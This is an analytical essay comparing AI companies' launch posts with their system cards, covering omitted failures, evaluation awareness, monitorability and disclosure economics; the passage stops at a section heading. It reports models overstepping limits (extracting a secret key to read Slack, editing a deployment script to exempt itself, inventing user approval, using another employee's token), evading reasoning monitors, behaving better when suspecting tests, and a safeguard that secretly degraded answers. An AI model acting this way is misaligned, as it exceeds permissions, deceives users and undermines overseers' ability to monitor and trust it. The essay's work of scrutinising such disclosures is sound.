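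OpenAI was more willing to print losses in the post's capability tables. Competitors appear in 26 of the 34 rows, and Astra loses to a Claude model in five. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Most of these five results come from public tests, so a reader could find a missing score elsewhere, but nobody outside OpenAI can look up how Claude would have done on OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

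Some blanks in the alignment table have innocent explanations. Two rows involve Auto-review, a second model in OpenAI's coding tool Codex that blocks commands it classifies as unsafe, and Anthropic's models don't normally run inside Codex. A competitor's misuse filters would probably have blocked many of the requests in the hacking test. But OpenAI ran the computer-use test on a generic setup to compare models fairly, and it could presumably have done the same for the hallucination row, where Astra's rate was 4.2%, down from Sol's 12.2%.

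### The finding about monitoring

Astra writes out its reasoning before it acts, and OpenAI has another model check that reasoning and the actions for signs of misbehavior. Monitorability, which is how well such a model can detect misbehavior, got worse in September, and OpenAI reported the decline in all three documents.

The fullest account is a long chapter in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On OpenAI's standard tests, Astra's reasoning contained less evidence of what the model was doing than Sol's did. Astra was also much better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. When the reasoning was of moderate length, Astra followed instructions about how to write it 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. When testers told Astra to do something forbidden and hide it, it sometimes escaped detection, though in one set of these tests a specialized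 monitor that could see both its actions and its reasoning caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks inside unrelated text.

OpenAI writes in that chapter that similar declines in later models would probably soon make it much less confident in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehavior. It also promises not to accept further decline "beyond a limit", which it doesn't specify, without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

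OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) plainly states that monitorability has decreased in the first sentence of its fifth point. That point is the longest of the seven and the only one that reports a regression. One of the others announces a dangerous capability in cybersecurity, and the rest cover new monitoring and ways in which Astra is safer than Sol. Someone who read only the overview would learn that Astra could evade OpenAI's monitors under some conditions and that the company was worried about the trend.

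The launch post covers monitorability in four sentences, after six paragraphs about improvements in alignment. OpenAI acknowledges there that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, "based on tests that explicitly asked it to evade monitoring". The system card reports a broader finding: monitorability also fell in tests that didn't ask the model to evade monitoring. In those tests, the gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at greater length, and a monitor that saw only the model's actions did better on Astra than on Sol. But a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse on Astra. A customer who reads only the post would reasonably conclude that the problem arises when someone tells the model to evade monitoring.

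The launch post qualifies the findings more strongly than the system card does. In both the overview and the card's introduction to the chapter, OpenAI says the findings are "largely" based on tests that told the model to evade monitoring, although the detailed results a few pages later include the ordinary tests. The post omits "largely". Its alignment table also has no row for monitorability, though OpenAI had several numbers it could have included.

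### What OpenAI left in the card

The post covers two tests of whether Astra respects restrictions, the honeypot and one in which Auto-review has just blocked a command. Astra had a perfect record on both. The card includes a third test, in which the model runs into a barrier such as an access error or a content-policy notice. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. This is a large improvement, and OpenAI notes that most of the situations were low-stakes and that the test left out the safeguards in its products. But someone who read only the post would not know that Astra still sometimes looks for ways around restrictions.

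OpenAI also simulated how Astra would behave when used inside the company, by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to models. An automated monitor raised 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol at the level OpenAI defines as behavior that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. In another, a safeguard allowed deployments only from reviewed code, and Astra changed the deployment script to make an exception for itself. Flags for searching for credentials were more common with Astra than with Sol, a regression that OpenAI mentions in one short sentence.

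In the same simulation, Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, up from 2.8% for Sol. The post omits this result and those of outside testers, who found much higher rates. This awareness could have explained Astra's better behavior, so OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had shown signs of it. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is somewhat reassuring, but the check could only exclude tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion that it was being tested.

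| Finding about Astra | Launch post | Safety overview | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a forbidden target in the honeypot test | 0%, down from 48% | A general statement that Astra stays within its authorized scope | 0%, down from 55% at maximum effort, with warnings about what a zero proves |
| Working around access errors and similar barriers | Absent | Absent | 19%, down from 64% |
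| Serious unauthorized actions in simulated office coding | Absent | About half as many flags as Sol | 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, down from 73, with examples |
| Searching for credentials | Absent | Absent | More flags than Sol |
| Signs of evaluation awareness | Absent | Absent | 9.6% of simulated tasks, up from 2.8% |
| Reasoning harder to monitor | Four sentences | One point of seven, the longest | A chapter |

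### The revisions of September 9

Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card's alignment chapter and recorded the changes, but not what prompted them, in a log at the top. The main addition was a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI asked readers to weigh the good results alongside the remaining failures, the signs of evaluation awareness, and the limits of monitoring.

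OpenAI put the same warning next to the honeypot result, explaining that the test involved two planted services during unusually hard hacking exercises and so gives limited evidence about other tasks. Even within the test, a model that attacks the honeypot in none of, say, 300 runs could still have a true attack rate as high as about 1%.

The revision also clarified how the honeypot related to Astra's training, which matters because a developer can train a model to pass a particular test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target this test or to reproduce the Hugging Face incident. Its training does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, so the test measures whether Astra also avoids them in an unfamiliar situation. If this account is right, the zero is more informative than a high score on familiar material would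 be.

OpenAI identified two other tests that it created after training Astra, so neither could have influenced the model. Astra never tried to get around the block in the Auto-review test, but it failed the test with access errors 19% of the time. These tests are probably the chapter's best evidence of how Astra handles restrictions that are new to it, and OpenAI included only the Auto-review result in the launch post.

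OpenAI also revised its discussion of metagaming, its term for a model reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored. OpenAI now stresses that it can measure only the metagaming a model writes down. It also added examples, and it removed a chart comparing different measures because it thought the chart was confusing.

The launch post reports the 0% without this warning. The separate overview page also omits a sentence about limitations that appears in the card's copy of the overview. The post is missing a correction in Astra's favor too, so these omissions may not come from reluctance to qualify a good result in public. On September 22 OpenAI fixed a misconfigured health test, and the card now lists Astra's score on the professional version as 64.7, while the post lists 63.4. OpenAI seems to update the card after release but not the post. Whatever the reason, far more people probably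 saw the 0% than will ever see the warning.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its restricted version, Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Like their 5.1 successors, they are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), has one paragraph on alignment. In it, Anthropic writes that the model's level of misaligned behavior in an automated assessment was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", an earlier Claude model, and refers readers to the system card for the rest.

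The sentence accurately reports that assessment. In the roughly 2,900 sessions of Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, Mythos 5's overall score was close to that of Opus 4.8. But an overall score can stay level while one kind of behavior gets worse and another improves. In the card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 does.

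Anthropic tested this using internal coding sessions in which earlier Claude models had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or altering a live database. It cut each record off just before the destructive step and let the new model continue. Mythos 5 took destructive actions and bypassed safety guardrails more often than Opus 4.8. When it caused damage, it was more likely to affect something shared, such as a common database, than code on one person's machine. Anthropic calls this an "apparent regression". It flagged only 1–2% of the sessions, and the rate in ordinary work should be lower because Anthropic had picked situations that had gone wrong before.

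The card also has examples from testing and from Anthropic's own use of the model. In one, Mythos 5 invented a message from the user approving a change to an experiment, and then made the change. In a simulated session, it found another employee's access token, wrote in its reasoning that using the token was "ethically questionable", and used it to submit code. A company deciding whether to let Fable 5 work on its databases would want to know about this behavior, but couldn't learn about it from the phrase "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8".

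Other regressions appeared in the system card but not in the launch post. Mythos 5 responded less well than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says it largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions in its own app. In a test with malicious instructions hidden in web pages, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 6.5% of the time with the safeguards then in use, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic developed new safeguards that reduced the rate to 0% and said it planned to deploy them.

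The post does admit some weaknesses. Anthropic warns that its misuse filters are stricter than it would like and sometimes catch harmless requests. It also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward a general way around them. Customers would have noticed the strict filters within days, so Anthropic had little to gain by not mentioning them.

### The intervention that the post did not mention

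One of Fable 5's safeguards reduced the quality of the model's help with building advanced AI systems, without any notice to the user. Anthropic has since replaced the passage describing it, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original and credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it. When Fable 5 received a request about, for example, the design of AI chips or the systems for training large models, Anthropic could alter the prompt or adjust the model to make its answers worse. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

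Whether this was a failure depends on who is judging. Anthropic intended this behavior because it worried about speeding up other developers who might have weaker safeguards, and its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models. A customer who paid for an answer and unknowingly got a deliberately weakened one would see it as a failure.

The launch post did not mention the intervention. Anthropic promises there to discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn", then covers filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one), and a new rule on keeping customer data. A copy from four days after the launch has the same list and records only one edit, on a different subject. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), from the small news site The Context, also noted at the time that the intervention was missing from the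 main announcement.

The omission made other parts of the post misleading. Anthropic said that when one of the three filters caught a request, the older Opus 4.8 would answer instead and the user would always be informed. It also said that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5. Sessions with secretly weakened answers also involved no switch, so the claim about performance was probably false for those few sessions.

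The reaction was quick and mostly hostile. Fortune (2026) reported that critics thought the intervention undermined the basic expectation that a tool will either do what someone asks or tell them it won't. According to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, researchers also worried that they had paid for deliberately worse answers. Dean Ball, a research fellow who writes about AI, called the practice "shockingly hostile and a terrible look".

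Anthropic ended the secrecy on June 11, two days after the launch. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company said a visible safeguard takes longer to get right because users can probe it for weaknesses. It said it had therefore chosen an invisible one, which could also be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8. The restriction remained, and Willison argued that Anthropic should have dropped it.

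Anthropic revised the card the same day. In its log, Anthropic says that an earlier version described different safeguards. It lists the sections it changed but doesn't reproduce the old wording. The revised card lists four subjects that trigger the new filters, but the launch post still listed three, although the fourth was no longer hidden.

### Is the post only shorter, or also kinder to the product?

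A launch post has to be short, so it will leave out almost everything in a 319-page system card. If length is the main reason for the omissions, posts should omit good and bad results at similar rates, and shorter documents should contain fewer failures than longer ones. If the shortening favors the product, posts should omit regressions more often than improvements, and OpenAI and Anthropic should qualify their bad results more carefully than their good ones.

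Some of the evidence is consistent with failures being left out to keep the post short, because OpenAI left out improvements too. The post doesn't mention that Astra resisted 99.79% of one set of attacks using hidden instructions, up from 96.23% for Sol, or that it did better than Sol on all six categories of a test for users under 18, though the card reports both. OpenAI also didn't always choose its most flattering numbers. It could have said that the honeypot rate fell from 55%, which was Sol's rate at maximum effort. It advertised that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate what it could do, though related tests in the card show differences of four and ten times. For over two weeks, the summary at the front of Anthropic's Fable 5 card mistakenly overstated the risk from misaligned behavior, giving it as "low" when the detailed assessment in the same card had concluded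 "very low".

But length doesn't explain what happened to the regressions, because both companies fitted them into documents shorter than their launch posts. OpenAI's overview is much shorter than its post, and devotes more words to the decline in monitorability than to any other point. The executive summary of the Fable 5 card is less than two pages long, but covers the reckless actions and the worse answers about self-harm. Anthropic's launch post is several times as long and mentions neither, though it includes fourteen customer testimonials and a video of the model playing Pokémon.

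Audience is a better explanation. The companies wrote the overview and the executive summary for people who want to know what might go wrong, and the posts for people they hoped would buy access. This could be harmless if the posts left out only what customers don't need. Few customers will monitor a model's reasoning, so four sentences about it may be enough for them. It is harder to defend leaving out a higher rate of destructive actions in a product that Anthropic sells for writing software, or a safeguard that secretly gives some customers worse answers.

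The omission of the hidden intervention is the hardest to explain by length, because Anthropic could have covered it with one more item in an existing list. It was also missing from the executive summary, at least in the June 11 version. Anthropic can't have wanted to keep it completely secret, because it described the intervention near the front of the card on launch day. The company may have thought that something affecting 0.03% of traffic was too minor for the announcement. Its critics cared more about whether they could trust the remaining answers than about how many requests were affected.

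Both launch posts therefore look more like a selection of favorable results than a shortened system card. The selection is mainly in which results the posts include, since the numbers they give mostly match the cards and are sometimes conservative. The clearest exceptions are OpenAI's narrower description of the monitoring tests and Anthropic's promise to cover each new safeguard. This could happen without anyone intending to hide a failure. A writer asked to describe what is new and better in a model would produce much the same post, and both companies published the missing results on the same day and linked to them.

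Two launches can't show how common the pattern is, particularly as one became well known because of an omission, but they do suggest where to look for it. Anthropic had another Claude model compare a draft of the Fable 5 card's alignment chapter, but not the launch post, with the company's internal discussions. The model found that the draft included every substantive concern from those discussions. Anthropic thought the review was broadly reasonable but slightly too favorable. A model from the same company is a weak auditor, but it was at least checking for missing failures.

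## Which failures are left out?

When OpenAI or Anthropic left a failure out of a launch post, readers could usually find it in the system card. Some failures are in neither document, and outsiders notice only that a result they expected is missing. These gaps come in five kinds. The developer may publish its document weeks late or not at all. It may skip a subject, report a result without the method, or report a result without explaining what it changes. It may also have stopped running a test that its earlier documents included.

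### No document, or a late one

In late March 2025, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview". It published a six-page model card three weeks later. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that governance experts thought Google had broken promises it made to the US government and at international summits. Google called that "inaccurate" and promised a more detailed technical report. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), that report came out on June 27, about three months after people began using the model.

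OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many tests. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Its safety tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, all below the level at which it would have held the model back. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside the company could know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

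OpenAI's argument is reasonable for dangerous capabilities. If a stronger model is already on sale and OpenAI has tested it, a weaker one probably adds little danger. The argument doesn't work for ordinary failures, because a weaker model may well make up more facts or comply with more harmful requests. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, made a related objection to Google's plan for one full report per model family. A version retrained for programming, for example, can behave very differently from the original model.

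Anthropic and OpenAI did not repeat this with their biggest launches of 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, whose cards they published on launch day. Mowshowitz published a detailed review of the Claude Fable 5.2 card within two days of that model's launch.

California's law has since required a report for models above its size threshold, so a developer can't skip one on the grounds that it sells a better model. But the law doesn't require developers to disclose known limitations, so a company could comply without reporting any failures. It can also publish a model card with little detail that relies on tests of an earlier model, as Google did for the catastrophic risks of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

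### Subjects that the documents skip

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, measured how often developers skip subjects. They collected the reports that came out with 186 models between 2018 and the third quarter of 2025, along with 248 sources from after release, 211 of them entirely the work of outsiders. They looked for seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes;
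- sensitive content, such as hate speech;
- unequal performance for different groups of people;
- environmental costs;
- privacy;
- financial costs;
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

Each source received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. A source got 0 if it didn't mention the subject, 1 for a vague mention such as "Our model can exhibit X," 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail for a reader to understand it. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

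That comparison makes developers look worse than they should. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for peer-reviewed work on each subject, so a study that ignored bias was unlikely to be included as a study of bias. A developer's report covers a whole model, and it scored 0 for every subject it left out. The 0.77, however, seems too high for what developers publish at launch. Averaging the researchers' quarterly scores over all 186 models gives about 0.56 for release-day reports, so the higher figure presumably includes material that developers published later.

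Of the seven subjects, developers covered sensitive content most consistently. They covered the working conditions of labelers and moderators least, in 8.06% of their reports, or about 15 of the 186. Almost no outside studies covered those conditions either. Outsiders can run their own tests for bias, but they can't find out what a company pays its moderators unless somebody tells them.

Coverage of environmental costs fell over time. It averaged 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022, 0.5 a year later, and 0.18 by the third quarter of 2025. Coverage of bias fell less steadily, from an average of 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rebounded to 1.09 the next quarter. That last quarter included only 11 models, so two or three thorough reports could account for much of the rebound. The decline is clearer at Meta, which reported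 bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 but only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

The averages for six developers, on the same scale from 0 to 3, differ widely by subject:

| Developer | Overall | Sensitive content | Bias | Unequal performance | Environment | Financial cost | Privacy | Labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
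| Google | 1.30 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 1.18 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | 1.29 | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Mistral | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

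Anthropic writes some of the longest cards in the industry but scores below DeepSeek. Most of an Anthropic card covers weapons, cyberattacks, deception and sabotage, which are not among the seven subjects.

The scores measure whether a developer reported something, not how good the test was, so a detailed account of a poor bias test would get a 3. One person scored most of the reports, although a second person independently scored 390 items as a check. Some of the researchers had worked on models or evaluations in the sample, which they disclose. The researchers also interviewed ten people at developers about their reasons for what they disclose, but the scores can't distinguish a company that never tested for bias from one that tested and didn't publish the result.

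*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) covers several of the subjects that Reuel and colleagues left out. Software searched the web for documentation of 50 models. Three language models then rated the coverage of each subject as detailed, superficial or absent, and the majority rating determined the score. Together, the 50 models lost 74% of the points available for deception, 62% for hallucination and 58% for child safety.

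Mamirov and colleagues call these the largest deficits, but the totals depend partly on the weights they chose. Tests for bias are worth three points, so they could account for at most 150 lost points. Resistance to jailbreaks is a fairer comparison because it is also worth four points. The sample included vision models too, and a test for deception may make little sense for some of them.

Most of the lost points probably came from smaller companies, since Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft each scored about 80% overall. xAI did as well as Anthropic with cards under ten pages long, which suggests that the method rewards having a specific passage on each subject and gives little credit for anything beyond that. The method can also understate what a developer disclosed, because a subject counts as absent if the search misses the passage about it. Developers make passages hard to find. In the cards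 that Mamirov and colleagues examined, information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings. The text of their paper refers to 23 subsections, but its scoring table lists 36.

In the **Foundation Model Transparency Index**, a team led by Stanford researchers scores companies on 100 indicators, from where the training data came from to how people use the finished model. The 2024 edition relied on information that the developers supplied themselves, as Mamirov and colleagues note. This helps the team learn things that are in no public document, but it depends on companies cooperating. The index is of limited use for finding omitted failures because, as Reuel and colleagues point out, it covers tests for risk only in aggregate. For example, a company could satisfy the indicator on evaluating unintentional harm without testing for bias.

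In the December 2025 edition of the Stanford index, the average score fell from 58 to 40. Some of that fall may be because the team introduced new indicators and added companies it hadn't scored before. xAI got 14 out of 100, one of the two lowest scores, but about 80% in the *Atlas* the same year. Both results can be right, because the *Atlas* gives 45 of its 100 points to risks and safety tests, which xAI's short cards do cover, while the Stanford index covers data, computing power and use much more fully. A claim that a developer is "transparent" therefore means little unless readers know which questions the developer was scored on.

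Even when a model card covers a subject, the passage may not help the reader. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had content specifically about safety. But this was often a general disclaimer, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone had tested the model or what had gone wrong. More popular models didn't have more thorough cards. The amount of detail depended mainly on the developer, which suggests that company habit matters more than demand from users.

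### Results without a method

Even a precise result can give a reader very little information. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody designed.

Reed and colleagues checked how fully three developers had explained their tests of whether a model can help with chemical and biological weapons. They applied STREAM, a checklist McCaslin helped write, to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google's full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025. The tests measure a dangerous capability, not a failure, but a reader would need the same information to interpret a failure rate.

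None of the three reports met seven of the 23 criteria, even partly. The most important gaps were these:

- **Example questions.** Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps for weaponizing an agent. Without an example, a reader can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.
- **Elicitation.** This is what testers do to get the best performance out of a model, such as giving it tools or several attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, it will solve the problem at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time. A developer could truthfully report either number.
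- **What would have changed the conclusion.** No developer specified concretely which results would have shown its judgment of the risk to be wrong.

Developers have good reasons for withholding some of this. A realistic question about weaponizing a virus is sensitive, and publishing the questions would let future models learn the answers in training. STREAM lets developers withhold details if a third party vouches for them. But these reasons don't explain why a developer wouldn't specify in advance what result would worry it. In November 2026, Mowshowitz was still complaining that Anthropic hadn't done this for its biology threshold.

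Companies also left out some information that a competitor had published, which shows that it was possible to publish it. Only Google gave margins of error for a virology test, but it left out the scores of human experts, which OpenAI and Anthropic included. Without them, Google's chart showed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models on six tests. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the chart, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of the test.

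Google met at most 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to any one test, counting partial successes, and Anthropic at most 11 of 23. OpenAI met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Scoring required some judgment, and the researchers let each company's safety team object before they finalized the scores. Treating the low scores as violations would be unfair, since the companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed.

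The problem extends well beyond weapons tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric, the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt wording or the maximum answer length. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result for the same combination, the outsiders' records included 16.6% of these settings and the developers' included none. Software gathered the records from databases, so it may have missed settings that developers published elsewhere. Readers usually can't compare sources instead, because only one party had published a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and test.

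### Results without a consequence

Sometimes a developer reports a number and explains how it was calculated, but readers still can't tell what the number should change. A dispute over evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2 is about this kind of gap.

Anthropic reported that the model showed evaluation awareness in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioral audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the method. An investigator examined each transcript with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity as well as its text. A judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. Transcripts counted toward the 43% if they scored 6 or higher, which required the awareness to be connected to "a concrete choice or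 action the model takes".

Anthropic did report that the model's awareness of being tested affected something, but cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The model might have refused harmful requests only because it suspected a test, or it might have pointed out that the scenario looked artificial and otherwise acted as usual. Readers can't tell how much of the 43% is of either kind. The outline of Mowshowitz's review, which focuses on what was new, has headings for goal-guarding and for awareness of graders, but none for an experiment that would measure the effect on behavior.

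Anthropic has run such experiments before. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has sections on suppressing the model's internal representation of being in a test, and on how this affected its behavior in honeypots and in longer audits. Researchers find the internal activity that accompanies recognizing a test, dampen it, and run the same scenario again. If misbehavior increases, the model was probably behaving better because it had recognized the test.

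In April 2026 Anthropic included similar work in the card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a reader's notes on that card, suppressing the model's evaluation awareness made it cooperate more with misuse but had a limited effect on deception. This is close to what cheema wanted to see for Mythos 5.2. One percentage isn't enough because the effect of awareness varies with the kind of misbehavior.

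One simpler way to estimate the effect is to edit a model's written reasoning, as Marius Hobbhahn of the testing group Apollo Research describes in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The model acted covertly more often when researchers removed passages in which it recognized a test, and less often when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none.

Editing the text works only if the model writes down its suspicions, and models may be doing that less reliably. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts that Anthropic accidentally trained Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in a way that put pressure on their written reasoning. This may have taught the models to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor. Anthropic disclosed the accident in both models' cards. The accident is a good reason to prefer measurements of internal activity, such as the one behind the 43% figure.

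Two days after Mythos 5.2 came out, peralice (2026) published a small outside test of its public version, Fable 5.2, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. In one honeypot, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When an added line told it that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This suggests that test results could make Fable 5.2 look considerably more honest than it is in ordinary use. But the test covered only one environment over a couple of days, and telling a model that it is in a test isn't the same as the model working that out. The result is very tentative, according to peralice, who later withdrew the original title, which had described the model as paranoid.

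In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but it behaved better when told the test's correct purpose and worse when told a wrong one. Some models may therefore do badly in tests because they misinterpret the test's purpose, for example by treating a restriction as something they are meant to get around.

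The two findings may be compatible. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behavior included the fact that the benchmark measured behavior, which nearly reveals the purpose. A high rate of evaluation awareness could mean that a card makes the model look safer or less safe than it is, and a reader needs to know which. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and real use directly. That figure would be more useful in system cards than the rate of awareness alone.

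### Tests that developers stop running

Developers also drop tests, often for good reasons. Once models score near the maximum on a test, the remaining differences between them come mostly from chance and faulty questions. Running the test again costs money, and reporting the result lengthens a document that is already too long. The questions may also have leaked into training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization.

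OpenAI's o3 report includes an example of how a saturated test can hide progress. OpenAI used a version of a virology test with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the organization that developed the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version had reached its limit and so didn't show the improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it.

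Changing a test can make a better model look worse. Suppose OpenAI had used the harder version for o3 and compared the result with o1's old score. Performance would have appeared to fall from 59% to 44%, when it had actually improved by nine points. Developers can avoid this problem by running at least one model on both versions. Economists do much the same when they change the basket of goods in a price index, calculating the index with both baskets for one period and joining the two series there. Without that overlap, readers can't compare models from before and after the change, even if the developer had good reasons for making it.

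Dropping a test is riskier when it measures a failure than when it measures a capability. If a model can solve certain algebra problems, its successors nearly always can too. Failures return more easily, because training that improves one kind of behavior can make another worse. If xAI had dropped its sycophancy test because Grok 4's rate of 7% seemed low enough, readers of its model cards could not have seen that the rate rose in Grok 4.1. When a failure is nearly solved, it would make sense for developers to keep running a scaled-down version of the old test and publish a single line if nothing has changed.

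Developers sometimes remove a whole subject from their safety framework instead. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which severe risks it tests for before release. The new version left out persuasion, meaning a model's ability to manipulate people into harmful actions or false beliefs. OpenAI planned to address that risk through its usage rules. Saturation wasn't the reason for the change. Kahn and Nolan reported that some experts praised the new framework as clearer, while others were alarmed by the changes. OpenAI made this change in a public policy, where critics could find it, but if a developer drops a test from a system card without mentioning it, readers have to compare the old and new cards to notice.

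### Why a gap looks the same as a clean result

Google's six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had no detailed results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce things like weapons instructions. According to Kahn and Nolan, Bankston suggested that Google might not have finished testing its most powerful model before releasing it, or might have finished and decided to hold the results until the full launch. A third possibility is that the testers had finished and found nothing Google considered worth reporting.

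The first possibility would be a failure of testing, the second a policy on publication, and the third fairly good news about the model. All three are consistent with the same six pages, so outsiders could have learned which one was true only from Google, from someone with access to its records, or by testing the model themselves.

A developer can remove some of this ambiguity with little effort. If it writes that it ran 500 conversations with simulated children and found no harmful answers, readers learn something about the model and can argue about whether 500 was enough. If it says it didn't test for this, a school knows to run its own checks before using the model. When a card doesn't mention children, the developer may have found no harmful answers, found some and left them out, or never run the test, in which case it doesn't know whether its model has the failure either.

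## Why would a company publish its own product's failures, and why stop there?

Developers publish more bad news than the law requires. No law clearly required OpenAI to report that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, or xAI to publish how often Grok gives dishonest answers under pressure. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the early 1980s, mostly in companies deciding what to tell investors. Their simplest theory predicts that almost every seller will disclose everything. AI developers plainly don't, and the reasons the theory fails for them explain much of what they do.

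### Why silence ought to look bad

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that economists now call unraveling. Imagine many sellers whose products range evenly in quality from 0 to 1. Each seller knows its product's quality and can prove it to buyers for free. A seller may keep quiet but can't lie. Buyers pay whatever they expect a product to be worth.

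If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay the average, 0.5. A seller with a quality of 0.9 would do better by proving it, and so would everyone else above 0.5. Once they disclose, the remaining sellers average 0.25, and buyers who work this out will pay them only 0.25. Now the sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 want to disclose too. The average of the rest then falls to 0.125, and this continues until every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose.

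Smith proves in a set of Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, that disclosure can't stop partway. Suppose every seller below some cutoff t stays silent. Buyers pay these sellers their average quality, t/2. But a seller just below the cutoff could get almost t by disclosing, which is more than t/2 unless t is 0, so the only stable cutoff is 0.

If this worked for system cards, readers would assume a missing test result was the worst possible one, and any developer with a better result would publish it quickly.

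### Two ways for silence to survive

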